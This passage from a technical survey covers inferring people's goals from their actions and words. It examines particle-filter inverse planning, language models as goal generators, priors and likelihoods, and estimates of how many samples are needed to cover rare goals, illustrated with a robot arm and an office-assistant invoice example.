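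In one scenario, the early moves misleadingly suggested "atom" and "custom", and both people and the two-particle version of the algorithm kept giving those goals high probabilities. With more particles, the algorithm mostly avoided this mistake because it proposed many new goals at every step. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that people look for new hypotheses only some of the time. Another possible explanation, based on Dasgupta and colleagues' model, is that people keep looking but mostly near their first guess.

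### How far to trust the comparison

The full algorithm's advantage in similarity is small. Its best score is 0.35, about a third of the way from exact inference's score to 0.44, the agreement between two halves of the participants. The remaining gap may be larger than it looks, because random variation within each half lowers their agreement. A perfect model compared with the average of all participants could score above 0.44.

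Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also used the same answers to fit the models and to compare them. They first chose the prior, β and the planning settings to make exact inference as similar to people as possible, within a limit on computing time. If anything, this favors exact inference. They then chose the generator and the number of particles to make the full algorithm as similar to people as possible. This second choice matters because with the weakest generator the similarity was between 0.29 and 0.32, about the same as for exact inference.

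The fitting also showed that people's guesses were spread more widely than ordinary word frequencies would suggest, since the best prior flattened those frequencies heavily. If the flattening was done in the usual way, a word 10,000 times as common as another in everyday text would be only 10 times as probable in the game. A builder who takes priors from general text could similarly misjudge what people are likely to do in a particular office.

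The best fit came with two particles, which gave a similarity of 0.354, compared with 0.336 to 0.342 for 5 to 50 particles. This small difference doesn't show that people keep two goals in mind. The two-particle version also came closest to matching how much participants varied, which is better evidence for a small number of particles. Dasgupta and colleagues' best fit in their first experiment used 230 samples, but that number isn't comparable because the samples were steps in a chain that can return to the same hypothesis many times.

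The researchers excluded 175 of the 800 scenario responses, 139 of them because the participant added guesses but never removed any. They attributed this to participants not following the instructions. But some of these participants may have stuck with their first guesses, and if so, excluding them makes people look more like a filter than they are.

Every goal was also a dictionary word, so most participants who failed to think of "chump" would have recognized it on seeing it. *From Theory of Mind to Theory of Environment* (2026) argues that when people guess what others are trying to do, they generally consider only goals they already know. If so, human guessing is a good model for quickly finding a goal in a large known space, but not for inferring a goal that uses an unfamiliar concept.

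Nobody seems to have repeated the study with new participants yet, and some later work has gone back to giving participants the possible answers. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026), 60 participants saw an agent's action on a set of building blocks and chose which of two final structures the agent was making. The paper's model correlated at 0.88 with their judgments about goals and actions. The result supports inverse planning in more realistic settings, but participants did not have to come up with the structures themselves.

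### What a poor generator costs

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tried four generators. The simplest completes any existing tower. The second completes the tower the agent has just added to, and the third looks for words that use a block the agent has just uncovered. The fourth combines the second and third. The table gives the average probability each assigned to the true word.

| Generator | Alone, 2 samples | With inverse planning, 2 particles | With inverse planning, 50 particles |
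|---|---|---|---|
| Any tower | 0.067 | 0.115 | 0.160 |
| Uncovered block | 0.073 | 0.118 | 0.165 |
| Latest tower | 0.141 | 0.163 | 0.176 |
| Latest tower, then uncovered block | 0.145 | 0.153 | 0.176 |

Without inverse planning, a generator that completes any tower instead of the best candidate gives the true word half the probability. More samples don't help, and the simplest generator reaches a probability of only 0.070 even with 50 samples. Inverse planning removes most of this difference when there are enough particles. It can do so only because all four generators complete words from letters on the table, so even the simplest can eventually propose the right word.

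Using the latest tower provides nearly all of the benefit, and also using the uncovered block adds little. For an office assistant, the equivalent would be to start with what the user just finished, before building elaborate rules about why they closed a window.

### What to copy from people

Inverse planning is much faster on a few generated goals than on every goal. The table shows the computing time on a laptop with the faster of two planning methods.

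| Method | Seconds per action | Average probability of the true word | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference | 7.31 | 0.153 | 0 |
| Full algorithm, 2 particles | 0.08 | 0.177 | 0.218 |
| Full algorithm, 20 particles | 0.44 | 0.173 | 0.069 |
| Full algorithm, 50 particles | 0.95 | 0.178 | 0.049 |
| Generator alone, 20 samples | 0.001 | 0.147 | 0.052 |

The approximation was more accurate than exact inference, which is a reason for suspicion. The generator may have helped because in many scenarios the agent completed visible fragments, a tendency missing from the model's prior. Part of the difference may also be chance, since what appears to be the same two-particle setup scored 0.177 here and 0.153 in the comparison of generators. The time savings are much more certain and should grow with the size of the dictionary.

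Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also scored the methods by expected reward minus a penalty for computation, a measure psychologists call resource rationality. The full algorithm always scored higher than exact inference. But if the penalty for checking a goal by inverse planning is large enough, guessing without checking scores higher than the full algorithm.

A builder should copy the way people generate and check goals, but have the system consider more of them. With two particles, the standard deviation is larger than the average, so one run may give the true word a high probability and the next may miss it. These errors partly cancel when researchers average over many runs or people, but an office assistant usually acts on a single run.

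The time constraints also differ. At 50 particles, each particle takes about 0.02 seconds. If the user acts every five seconds, r is about 260, and the formula from Vul and colleagues' model gives about 15 samples instead of one. The assistant can also compute while the user is busy, so sampling delays it even less. It may be better to use extra time for planning than for adding particles. With the slower planning method, 20 particles reached an average of 0.204 and took 2.1 seconds per action.

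Proposing new goals after every action helps a recognizer avoid getting stuck on a misleading first guess, as long as it checks each new goal against all the actions observed so far. If it checked only the latest action, it would ignore the earlier evidence.

Finding an uncommon goal takes more draws. If the generator proposes the true goal with probability 0.01 on each draw, a filter that draws two goals at each of 12 steps has a 21 percent chance of drawing it at least once. With 20 draws per step, the chance is 91 percent.

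The builder should also check which goals the generator rarely proposes. An assistant that learns from what users usually do will seldom propose fraud or a foolish mistake as the explanation for an action, much as people seldom think of them. This gap may be acceptable if the assistant only fetches documents, but not if its job is to spot altered invoices.

Outside word games, the hardest part is getting statistics on which subgoals occur together. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) proposes using a language model to generate new hypotheses for a particle filter, and warns that these may be biased or stereotyped. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a robot working alongside a person predicts the person's long-term goal and asks a question when the expected information is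 worth the interruption.

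## Using language models to propose goals and a probabilistic model to score them

Large language models learn from text about many everyday activities, including office work and cooking, so they can partly make up for the missing statistics on subgoals. Given a description of the situation, a language model can suggest goals that the builder never listed.

The recognizer still has to check these suggestions against what the person did. Most of the systems below do this with ordinary code. Some use the language model only to propose goals, while others also use it to supply the prior, the likelihoods or even the structure of the probabilistic model.

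### Candidate goals for a robot arm

In the joystick-controlled robot arm that Fu and colleagues built, goals enter the particle filter in five steps.

1. An object detector turns the camera image into a written description of the scene.
2. The language model receives this description, along with the goals the user has already completed or rejected. Many requests run in parallel, and each proposal names an action and an object, such as Open(Oven).
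3. A language model merges proposals that mean the same thing.
4. The system stops reading proposals once few of them are new (the next section explains the rule) and drops goals that came up only once. Each remaining goal starts with a weight equal to its share of the remaining proposals.
5. The user's joystick input reweights the goals until the next set of proposals arrives.

Merging proposals that mean the same thing changes the weights as well as the length of the list. Suppose four of ten proposals are "clean the plate", three are "open the oven" and three are "pull the oven door open". Without merging, cleaning the plate would start as the most probable goal, although six proposals are about opening the oven.

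For step 5, let θ be the angle between the user's input, averaged over one second, and the motion that would serve a goal. The likelihood is

P(input | goal) ∝ exp(β × (cos θ + 1))

With β = 1, a goal that lies straight ahead gains a factor of 7.4 over one that lies directly behind, at every update.

No weight may rise above 0.95. This cap discards some evidence, but it lets the robot respond faster when a user changes their mind. Suppose a sponge and an oven lie in opposite directions and start out equally probable. The user steers toward the sponge for ten updates, then turns toward the oven. The oven's weight passes 0.8, the level at which the robot starts helping, after three updates rather than the eleven it would take without the cap.

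When the robot withdraws because no goal fits the user's input, the next request to the language model includes this failure. The true goal may be missing from the proposed goals. The language model also writes the code that produces the motions, so a bug in that code can produce a bad motion for the true goal and make that goal look improbable.

When the system has no code for a goal, it assumes straight-line motion toward the object. It then predicts the same motion for "open the oven" and "clean the oven", so joystick input doesn't help distinguish them. Their relative weights remain those set by the language model's proposals.

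The robot also acts only on the single most probable goal. If opening the oven has a weight of 0.5 and cleaning it has 0.45, neither passes the 0.8 threshold and the robot does nothing, even though both goals begin with moving to the oven. Summing each motion's value over all the goals would have let it help.

As described earlier, 11 of the 12 people who tried the arm preferred the new system to the alternatives, and it saved them steering time but not total time. One alternative, SAPS, uses a trained robot policy and had an advantage because users stated their goals aloud. Another, CASPER, uses a language model to infer one intended task and completes it automatically. In the two scenes where the new system started with prepared code, it succeeded more often and finished sooner than SAPS or CASPER. It also inferred goals more accurately than CASPER. Participants said CASPER "kept interrupting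 by predicting the wrong goal."

In a third scene, with no prepared code, participants repeated each task three times with the new system. Their success rate reached 100 percent by the third attempt, compared with about 67 percent for SAPS. Some of that gain may come from practice, since participants repeated the tasks only with the new system. The objects also had markers on them, so none of the systems had to recognize them. The study is good evidence that people like light assistance they can easily override, but weaker evidence about the inference itself, because the systems differ in much more than how they generate goals.

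### The prior

A language model can consider circumstances that a fixed prior would miss. If the office user opens the March invoices a week before the tax deadline, they are more likely than usual to be preparing a tax return. A designer would struggle to write down every such rule.

*Language Models as Informative Goal Priors in a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Lunis and colleagues, 2023) uses language models for both the prior and the proposals in an inverse-planning recognizer. The researchers report that the models were usefully informative compared with a baseline prior based on the structure of the goals. The published abstract gives no figures, so it supports the general approach but doesn't show how much accuracy a builder could expect to gain.

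It is easy to count the evidence twice. If the prompt describes the actions that the recognizer will score, the language model's answer is closer to a posterior than to a prior. In the invoice example, the correct posterior for the supplier dispute is 0.72. If a language model is given both clicks and returns the correct posterior for all three goals, and the recognizer then multiplies by the likelihoods of the same clicks, the dispute's probability rises to 0.96. The prompt that proposes candidates can include the actions, provided the importance weights correct for their influence, but the prompt that sets the prior should not.

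People also probably write more about disputes with suppliers than about routine filing, so a prior from a language model may assign too high a probability to disputes. A builder with even a few hundred past sessions can compare the prior with how often each goal occurred in them.

### The likelihood of what someone says

People often tell an assistant part of what they want. A planner can't compute the probability of a sentence, but a language model can.

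*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents CLIPS, a system that uses a language model only to score the person's words. For each possible goal, a planner works out a joint plan for the person and the assistant. CLIPS picks a few important actions from the plan, such as handing over a key, and writes them as a formal command. Given some examples, the language model estimates the probability that someone would express this command in the words the person used. CLIPS adds up these probabilities over the commands the plan could have produced, then multiplies the result by the planner's likelihood for the person's own actions.

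The language model therefore only has to estimate how people phrase requests. It doesn't have to reason about where the keys and doors are, so even a small model from the GPT-3 family was good enough. The researchers chose base models, which lack the later training that turns a language model into a chat assistant, because they spread probability over more phrasings.

In one problem, the person asks for a red key when three are available. CLIPS infers from the person's movements which gem they want, and so which key they mean. In another, the person asks for one red key but needs two to reach the gem, and CLIPS fetches both.

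The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 problems with keys and gems and 25 household tasks, such as setting a table. The results table shows the average probability of the true goal.

| Method | Keys and gems | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Instructions only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4V, without a planner | 0.29 | not tested |
| 100 human participants | 0.67 | not tested |

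Guessing among four gems would score 0.25, so GPT-4V was barely better than chance. It received a single image per problem and dates from 2023, so its score is little evidence about current models. The gain from combining words and actions is better evidence than the comparison with GPT-4V, because the instructions-only and actions-only versions are the same system with one source of information removed.

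An assistant that takes part in the task can infer the wrong goal if it treats its own actions as evidence. CLIPS scores joint plans, so it could also score the assistant's part in them. If it did, an assistant that had been standing still would infer that the person probably had a goal that needed no help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoid this by updating only on the person's actions and words.

CLIPS also considers all the goals that remain plausible and acts to minimize the expected cost of reaching the person's goal. When someone asks it to unlock a red door and there are two, it unlocks the one that leads to both the blue and the green gem. If it followed the robot arm's rule of acting on one goal, it would miss this choice whenever the two gems were about equally probable.

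CLIPS scores every goal on a fixed list, either 4 gems or 6 to 12 household tasks. The CLIPS paper says that this stops working when there are too many goals, plans and commands, and suggests using language models to propose commands within a grammar. CLIPS would also have trouble interpreting a remark like "I'm in a hurry", which doesn't describe any step of a plan. The language model would still give the remark some probability under each command, but the differences between those probabilities would probably mean very little.

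*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar model for an outside observer who watches a person and a robot work together. There are again only four possible goals, each a gem of a different color. In one example, the person says, "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" The person could have reached the green gem without help, and the red gem is closer to a different door, so the request makes the yellow and blue gems more likely before anyone moves. The model's inferences correlated with people's at 0.965 when both had the instructions and at 0.925 when neither did.

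*Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma et al., 2024) replaces the fixed list with a finite set of goals, written in ordinary language, that an assistant updates during the conversation. The assistant adds a goal when the user expresses a preference that no goal in the set represents, and it removes goals that have become unlikely. To estimate the likelihood of what the user said under each candidate goal, it has the language model play a user with that goal, as *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* describes.

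This approach covers goals that no planner could represent, such as dealing with a supplier without offending anyone. But the same language model generates both the goals and the imaginary users, so if it misrepresents how people with a certain goal talk, nothing in the calculation will correct the error.

A later version, *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025), replaces the probabilities with comparisons. The language model reads the conversation and compares candidates two at a time. A candidate with w wins and l losses scores

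(w + 1) / (w + l + 2)

The system accepts the candidate if this score is high enough and is based on enough comparisons. Comparing two goals may be easier for a language model than giving each a number, but a win rate is not a posterior probability. Among ten candidates, the second best could win eight of its nine comparisons and score 0.82, even if its posterior probability were 0.01. And if the true goal is missing, some other candidate will still win most of its comparisons.

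### The likelihood of what someone does

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, by Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, describes a system that uses a language model both to propose candidate preferences or goals and to supply the likelihood of actions. For each candidate, the system separately prompts the model to estimate how probable each available action would be for someone with that preference or goal. Code makes these probabilities add up to one and then applies Bayes' rule.

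In the first study, an agent walks between rooms to choose a restaurant. It heads for the Japanese restaurant, finds it closed, turns back and eats at the Chinese one, without going to the Mexican one. The sensible conclusion is that it likes Japanese food best and Chinese food second. GPT-4o had written 20 candidate preferences in advance, including this one, which started with a probability of 5 percent. The full system raised that to a posterior probability of 48.4 percent. GPT-4o alone raised it to 11.9 percent when it did everything in a single step-by-step answer, and lowered it to 1.2 percent when it answered directly.

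The gain could come from asking about each candidate separately or from doing the arithmetic in code. A second study, with ten journeys and seven language models, tested the effect of each. When code applied Bayes' rule, the results for all seven models correlated significantly with those of an exact Bayesian model. When the language models applied the rule to their own likelihoods, the results for only three did. GPT-4o, the strongest of the seven, did equally well either way, and much better than when asked for the answer directly. Doing the arithmetic in code therefore helped mainly the weaker models, while breaking the question into parts also helped the strongest. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may need less of this help.

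The third study fixed less of the problem in advance. Carol wants to book a restaurant for a colleague, Alice, and watches what Alice eats on four occasions. On three of them, Alice can't have what she likes, for example because she is ill. GPT-4o wrote 20 possible preferences and, for each occasion, six things Alice might do. The system gave two of Alice's true preferences, Thai and Indian food, a combined probability of 0.37. GPT-4o alone gave them 0.05 and mostly concluded that she liked plain food. The system did better because it considered what else Alice could have done, and eating soup when ill is weak evidence of a person's tastes. The test used only one story, though, and another language model played Alice.

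To connect what Alice did with the six actions on the list, Gelpí and colleagues measured how similar the descriptions were and turned the similarities into weights with an exponential formula. If they applied no further scaling, this throws away most of the evidence. Suppose the true action has a similarity of 0.9 to its match on the list and 0.3 to the other five. The match then gets only 27 percent of the weight. An action twelve times as probable under one goal as under another (0.6 compared with 0.05) would favor the first goal by a factor of only about 1.4. Asking a language model which listed action matches, and allowing the answer "none", would lose less of the evidence.

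*Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) also has a language model generate the actions a person could have taken instead. A second component rates each one for desire, risk and physical effort, and a conventional inverse-planning model takes these ratings as its inputs. This compromise is useful because a person could check the language model's estimates, and the formula that turns them into probabilities stays the same in every situation. But the ratings depend on which alternatives the language model generates. If it omits phoning the supplier, writing an email may look like the only reasonable way to complain, and the recognizer will infer too little from the user's choice to write one.

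### A translation into a formal model

A language model can also write the input for a planner, while conventional programs compute the likelihoods and the posterior. Ying, Collins and colleagues tested this in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) on written descriptions of a game show in which a contestant called Alice wants one of three trophies, some of them behind locked doors.

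GPT-3.5 translates each description into code for the layout, the rules and what Alice did, using two or three worked examples. The system rejects code that won't run. It then builds a map that fits the description, finds an optimal plan for each trophy, and computes the posterior over trophies, assuming Alice is Boltzmann-rational.

In one scenario, the gold trophy is 2 steps east of Alice, the silver is 3 steps south and the bronze is 5 steps south. Alice walks 4 steps south. She has passed the silver trophy, so she is probably going for the bronze. With β = 1 and NIPE's prior, which favors nearby trophies, the bronze has a probability of more than 0.8. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favored the silver when they answered directly, perhaps because it was closer.

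Over 18 scenarios, NIPE's answers correlated at 0.927 with people's judgments, compared with 0.658 for GPT-4 and 0.100 for GPT-3.5. NIPE itself used GPT-3.5, so a language model that could hardly answer the questions could still translate them well enough for a planner to answer. GPT-4 did fairly well on the simpler scenarios, but its answers had almost no correlation with people's when a door needed a key of a different color. In some cases, it seemed not to apply this unusual rule.

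A translation can be wrong and still pass every check. If the text calls for keys of a different color but the code requires the same color, the code will still run, and the planner will produce precise probabilities for the wrong game. Ying and colleagues used a single valid translation per scenario because pilot runs showed little variation. In a messier setting, a developer could request several translations and check whether the posteriors agree. This would catch occasional errors but not one that the model makes every time.

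The researchers also supplied the object types, a generator for possible maps, and the examples. Every description named the three trophies. For the office assistant, someone would have to specify what an invoice is and what the software can do with it before a language model could write goals in those terms.

### The whole model

In *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the language model also chooses the structure of the probabilistic model. Given a story and a question, AutoToM extracts what people did and said, then proposes a small model with only the mental states that seem necessary, such as a goal or a belief. The language model suggests a few values for each unknown and estimates every conditional probability. The program discards unlikely values and computes the answer.

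If the answer is too uncertain, AutoToM adds another mental state or looks further back in the story. It scores a model by

−(entropy of the answer) − 0.02 × (number of mental states in the model)

where entropy measures uncertainty. It stops when the score reaches −0.693, which is what an even split between two options would score without the penalty.

In one story, a florist named Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them, and she then starts arranging them in a bouquet. The program estimates the probability that she believes the roses are fresh. Its first model includes only the state of the roses, what Kavya sees and what she believes, and gives a probability of 0.50. The second adds her action and her goal. Someone who wants a beautiful bouquet wouldn't choose roses she thought were damaged, so the probability rises to 0.97 and the program stops.

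This procedure favors models that assign high probability to one answer, but a wrong model can do that too. When a model includes three mental states, AutoToM accepts its answer to a two-option question once the probability of one option reaches about 0.67, whether or not that option is right.

On MuMA-ToM, a benchmark about several people interacting in a home, AutoToM answered 77 percent of the goal questions correctly. GPT-4o, which AutoToM used for its estimates, answered 57 percent correctly on its own. On MMToM-QA, where someone searches an apartment for an object, AutoToM answered 62 percent of the goal questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 32 percent. AutoToM did better on that benchmark's questions about beliefs, with 89 percent correct. Because the questions come with answer options, these results measure how well AutoToM chooses between given goals and don't test whether it could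 propose the right one itself.

Zhang and colleagues report that AutoToM sometimes proposes irrelevant hypotheses, misjudges likelihoods when several hypotheses are similar, and overlooks relevant mental states. The second problem is serious for goal inference because a language model will propose similar goals together, such as "dispute the invoice" and "query the invoice". AutoToM also averaged about 30 calls to the language model per question, which is acceptable for analyzing a story but slow for an assistant that has to respond between clicks.

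### A planner's likelihood or a language model's

Several of these systems have answered the 300 goal questions in MMToM-QA. Each question has two options, so random guessing is right about half the time.

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| People | 74.0% |
| Gelpí and colleagues' system, with GPT-4 | 67.5% |
| AutoToM, with GPT-4o | 62.3% |
| BIP-ALM, with a small fine-tuned model | 61.7% |
| GPT-4 alone | 34.0% |
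| GPT-4o alone | 32.3% |

The benchmark's creators built BIP-ALM, which combines a language model with a symbolic planner. AutoToM used both video and text, while the BIP-ALM figure is for text only, so small differences in the table mean little. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o did clearly worse than guessing, which suggests a systematic mistake. When the person's beliefs changed during the search, GPT-4 got only 2.7 percent of the questions right, while Gelpí and colleagues' system got 80.4 percent right with the same language model. When the person had a false belief, their system got only 46.6 percent right, compared with 76.7 percent for human participants.

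None of these experiments replaces a planner's likelihoods with a language model's while keeping the candidates and prior the same, so the choice between them has to rest on less direct evidence. The best evidence for planners comes from NIPE and CLIPS, where a planner tracked distances, keys and detours that language models alone got wrong. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case, where a model gave every candidate equal probability after one block move because no candidate mentioned where the block had gone. A planner can compute how much easier or harder a move makes each goal to reach, even when the goal doesn't mention the block.

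There is also good evidence for using language models to estimate likelihoods. In the restaurant study, a posterior computed from GPT-4o's likelihoods correlated at 0.94 with the exact model's. Language models can also take into account that Alice is ill, which a planner can do only if someone has already specified how much illness should count against choosing a curry.

Errors in either kind of likelihood multiply with each action. If a language model overestimates the probability of each action under the wrong goal by a factor of 1.5, relative to the right goal, ten actions will give the wrong goal an undeserved advantage of about 58 to 1. A planner with the wrong costs can cause the same problem, but a programmer can find and correct those costs because they are written in one place. A language model's estimates may change with the wording of the prompt.

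For the office assistant, I would use a planner for steps with a clear effect in the software, such as filtering a list or filling in a form, and a language model for emails and other free text, as CLIPS does with instructions. Where only a language model will work, the builder should use it to get a probability for each action on a full list of possible next actions, and scale these to add up to one. Otherwise the model may assign 80 percent each to opening an invoice, filtering the list and emailing the supplier as the next action. The builder can then check, using past sessions with known goals, whether actions given a 20 percent probability happened about 20 percent of the time.

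## Finding and correcting for goals that were never proposed

Past sessions can reveal bad scores, but a goal that nobody proposed has no score to check. Suppose the office user opened the March invoices and filtered them by one supplier to find a duplicate payment. We assign this goal a prior of 0.1 and each action a probability of 0.9 under it, then multiply the other three priors by 0.9 so that all four sum to 1.

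The user then sorts the list by amount, which puts equal payments next to each other. Someone looking for a duplicate would do this with probability 0.8, someone in a dispute with probability 0.3, and someone with either of the other goals with probability 0.05. The table shows the posteriors with and without the fourth goal on the list.

| Goal | Short list, after filtering | Short list, after sorting | Full list, after filtering | Full list, after sorting |
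|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax return | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Budget | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Supplier dispute | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Duplicate payment | not listed | not listed | 0.37 | 0.67 |

Sorting by amount is evidence for the duplicate-payment goal, but with the short list it raises the probability of the dispute goal from 0.72 to 0.94. An assistant that acts when a goal's probability exceeds 0.8, as the robot arm does, would now start helping with the wrong goal.

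Let m be the total posterior probability that a full list would give to the missing goals. Then for each listed goal,

reported posterior = correct posterior / (1 − m)

Every reported posterior is about 1.6 times too high after the filtering, when m is 0.37, and three times too high after the sorting, when m is 0.67. As in the first section, normalization hides this error, and the ratios between the listed goals are still correct. A better planner wouldn't help, because the likelihoods of the three listed goals were already right. The builder needs to improve coverage, the probability that the true goal is among the candidates.

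### How many draws it takes

If a generator proposes a goal with probability q on each independent draw, n draws all miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 0.02, the goal appears once in 50 draws on average, but 50 draws miss it 36 percent of the time. For a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, the recognizer needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.98)

or 149 draws after rounding up. For small q, this is roughly 3/q.

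The calculation assumes that q is the same in every situation. Suppose instead that the generator proposes the duplicate payment 4 percent of the time in half of the relevant sessions and never in the other half. The average is still 0.02, but 149 draws now find the goal in only about half the sessions, and more draws would not find it in the rest.

Drawing the goal once may also not be enough to estimate its probability. Suppose the generator proposes the dispute with probability 0.60, the budget with 0.20, the tax return with 0.18 and the duplicate payment with 0.02. In 149 draws, the duplicate payment appears three times on average but could easily appear once or five times. Its correct posterior after the filtering is 0.37, but the importance-weighted estimate would be about 0.16 if it appeared once and about 0.49 if it appeared five times.

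Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, worked out how many draws such weights need. The answer depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the proposal distribution Q matches the target P:

D = Σ P(G) × ln(P(G) / Q(G))

The target here is the posterior. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that about exp(D) draws are necessary and sufficient under a condition that often holds in large problems.

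Because the number of draws grows as exp(D), a poor generator needs a very large number of them when goals are combinations. Suppose that, for the user who may be settling any of 40 supplier accounts, the recognizer assigns 90 percent probability to one answer for each account separately after seeing the actions. A generator that gives each answer a probability of 0.5 has a divergence of 0.37 per account, or 14.7 in total, so it needs about 2.5 million draws. If the generator gives the more probable answer for each account a probability of 0.8, the total divergence falls to 1.5 and exp(D) to about 4. These are orders of magnitude, and a cautious builder would allow perhaps a hundred draws in the second case, but improving the generator still helps far more than buying a faster computer.

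The condition is that ln(P/Q) should be nearly the same for most of the goals the posterior favors. It fails in the four-goal example, where D is 0.8 and the formula suggests two draws. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, found an exact condition that covers cases like this. Roughly, the number of draws has to be large compared with P/Q for nearly every goal the posterior makes likely. For the duplicate payment, P/Q is 0.37/0.02, or about 18, so a few hundred draws would be reasonable.

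### Why the samples can't reveal what they missed

To use either result, the builder has to know the posterior, which is what the recognizer is meant to find. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that judging from the samples instead, for example by checking how much the weights vary, can fail badly. In one of their examples, the proposal distribution is the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, and the target is the same count for a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time. As the number of draws rose to a million, the error estimated from the samples stayed fairly small while the real error was much larger.

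They suggest a different check, dividing the largest weight by the sum of all the weights and averaging this share over repeated runs. If the average is below, say, 0.01, no single draw dominates and the sample is probably large enough. The check worked well in their coin example, but they also give a case where it fails, and that case closely resembles a missing goal.

Suppose a generator proposes a million goals equally often, and one of them has just over half the posterior probability while the rest share the remainder equally. A sample of a thousand draws will miss that goal 99.9 percent of the time. When it does, each draw has a thousandth of the total weight, so the sample passes the check.

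### When one goal has many wordings

To compute an importance weight, the recognizer needs Q for the goal it drew. In the word-stacking game of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, each goal has one spelling, so computing Q is manageable. A language model might word the same goal as "find a duplicate payment", "check whether we paid twice" or "look for a double charge", so Q for that goal is the sum of the probabilities of every wording the model could have produced.

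Some language models provide the probability of the exact text they generate, but dividing by that probability makes a goal look too probable if people can describe it in many ways. Each wording contributes the goal's full prior on average, so a goal with three wordings gets three times the weight it should.

A simpler solution is to merge different wordings of the same goal, then score each distinct goal by its prior times its likelihood, ignoring how often the language model proposed it. The resulting posteriors are exact given the goals on the list, so they don't vary from 0.16 to 0.49 as described above. The recognizer no longer needs Q, but it needs a prior from somewhere else, such as records of past sessions.

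Fu and colleagues' robot arm instead uses its proposal counts as the prior, which builds in the language model's biases. If the invoice example starts from the generator's probabilities rather than the true priors, the duplicate payment's posterior is 0.04 instead of 0.37 after the filtering, and 0.11 instead of 0.67 after the sorting. The goal is on the list and its likelihoods are correct, but the user would have to provide several more pieces of evidence to make up for the wrong prior.

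### What a coverage estimate covers

The robot arm's rule for when to stop reading proposals comes from a statistical method named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing. Let n be the number of proposals so far and f₁ the number of distinct goals that have come up exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of coverage is

1 − f₁/n

If many goals have been proposed only once, there are probably others that haven't been proposed at all. With 40 proposals and two goals seen once, the estimated chance that the next proposal will be a goal already seen is 1 − 2/40, or 0.95. Fu and colleagues stop at that value.

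This number estimates the probability that the language model's next proposal will be one it has already made. It does not directly measure the probability that the list contains the user's goal. Suppose the list contains the dispute, the budget and the tax return. These make up 98 percent of the model's proposals, but only 90 percent of users' goals before they act and 63 percent of the goals of users who open and filter the March invoices. If the model never proposed the duplicate payment, the first figure would rise to 100 percent and the other two would stay the same.

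A generator that repeats itself therefore does well on this test. The search can also end early by chance, because the robot processes the proposals one at a time. If the first two proposals are the same, f₁ is zero and the estimated coverage is already 1. With the probabilities above, this happens 43 percent of the time. Fu and colleagues don't mention a minimum number of proposals when they describe the rule, so anyone who uses it should add one.

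The robot also drops goals that came up only once. This removes some odd suggestions before they reach the planner, but it also removes rare true goals. With 50 draws and q = 0.02, the true goal has a 36 percent chance of never appearing, a 37 percent chance of appearing once and being dropped, and a 26 percent chance of staying on the list. To keep it with 95 percent probability, the robot would need 236 draws, compared with 149 without this rule. Scoring an odd suggestion against the user's actions usually takes little computation, so it makes more sense to drop it after scoring.

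The estimate also depends on how finely the system separates goals. Fu and colleagues treat two proposals as the same if they describe the same action on the same object. If the office assistant merged everything about a supplier into one goal, it would report high coverage sooner but couldn't tell a dispute from a duplicate payment.

The Good–Turing formula is more useful when a builder applies it to users' goals. If 200 past sessions with known goals include 30 goals that occurred only once, the next session has about a 15 percent chance of having a goal not in the records. A more direct test is to run the generator on each past session and count how often it proposes the true goal. This needs a fair number of sessions, because a generator that misses none of 60 goals could still have a true miss rate of about 5 percent.

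### How much language models repeat themselves

Jiang and colleagues, in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), tested more than 70 language models on 100 open-ended requests, each with many good answers. They found that a model often repeats itself when asked again, and that different models often give very similar answers. In their best-known example, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers formed two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver.

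Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the experiment with 15 newer models. They had a language model label what each of the 750 answers compared time to. Some answers offered several metaphors, and the river appeared in 80.5 percent of answers and the weaver in 13.6 percent. The many other metaphors included a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle. Answers that the original researchers had collected from 43 other models showed the same pattern, with the river in 90.2 percent.

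Rare goals are hard to find when a goal generator produces one goal very often and many others rarely. The model can produce the rare goals without retraining, but independent draws mostly return the common one.

But this evidence comes from metaphors, and time was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested. They also point out that neither study has a human baseline, and that "time is a river" is an old and popular metaphor among people. For goal inference, the right amount of variety depends on the users. If 80 percent of the people who take certain actions are in a supplier dispute, a generator that proposes a dispute 80 percent of the time is doing well.

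Jiang and colleagues measured the variety of answers by converting them into vectors and treating a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20 to 32 percent of pairs with different ideas also exceed 0.8, depending on how they separated the ideas. Pairs in the original study exceeded it two to three times as often, so there is still some convergence, but the threshold is a poor way to tell whether two answers contain the same idea. A builder should measure variety by counting distinct goals instead.

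### Widening the proposals

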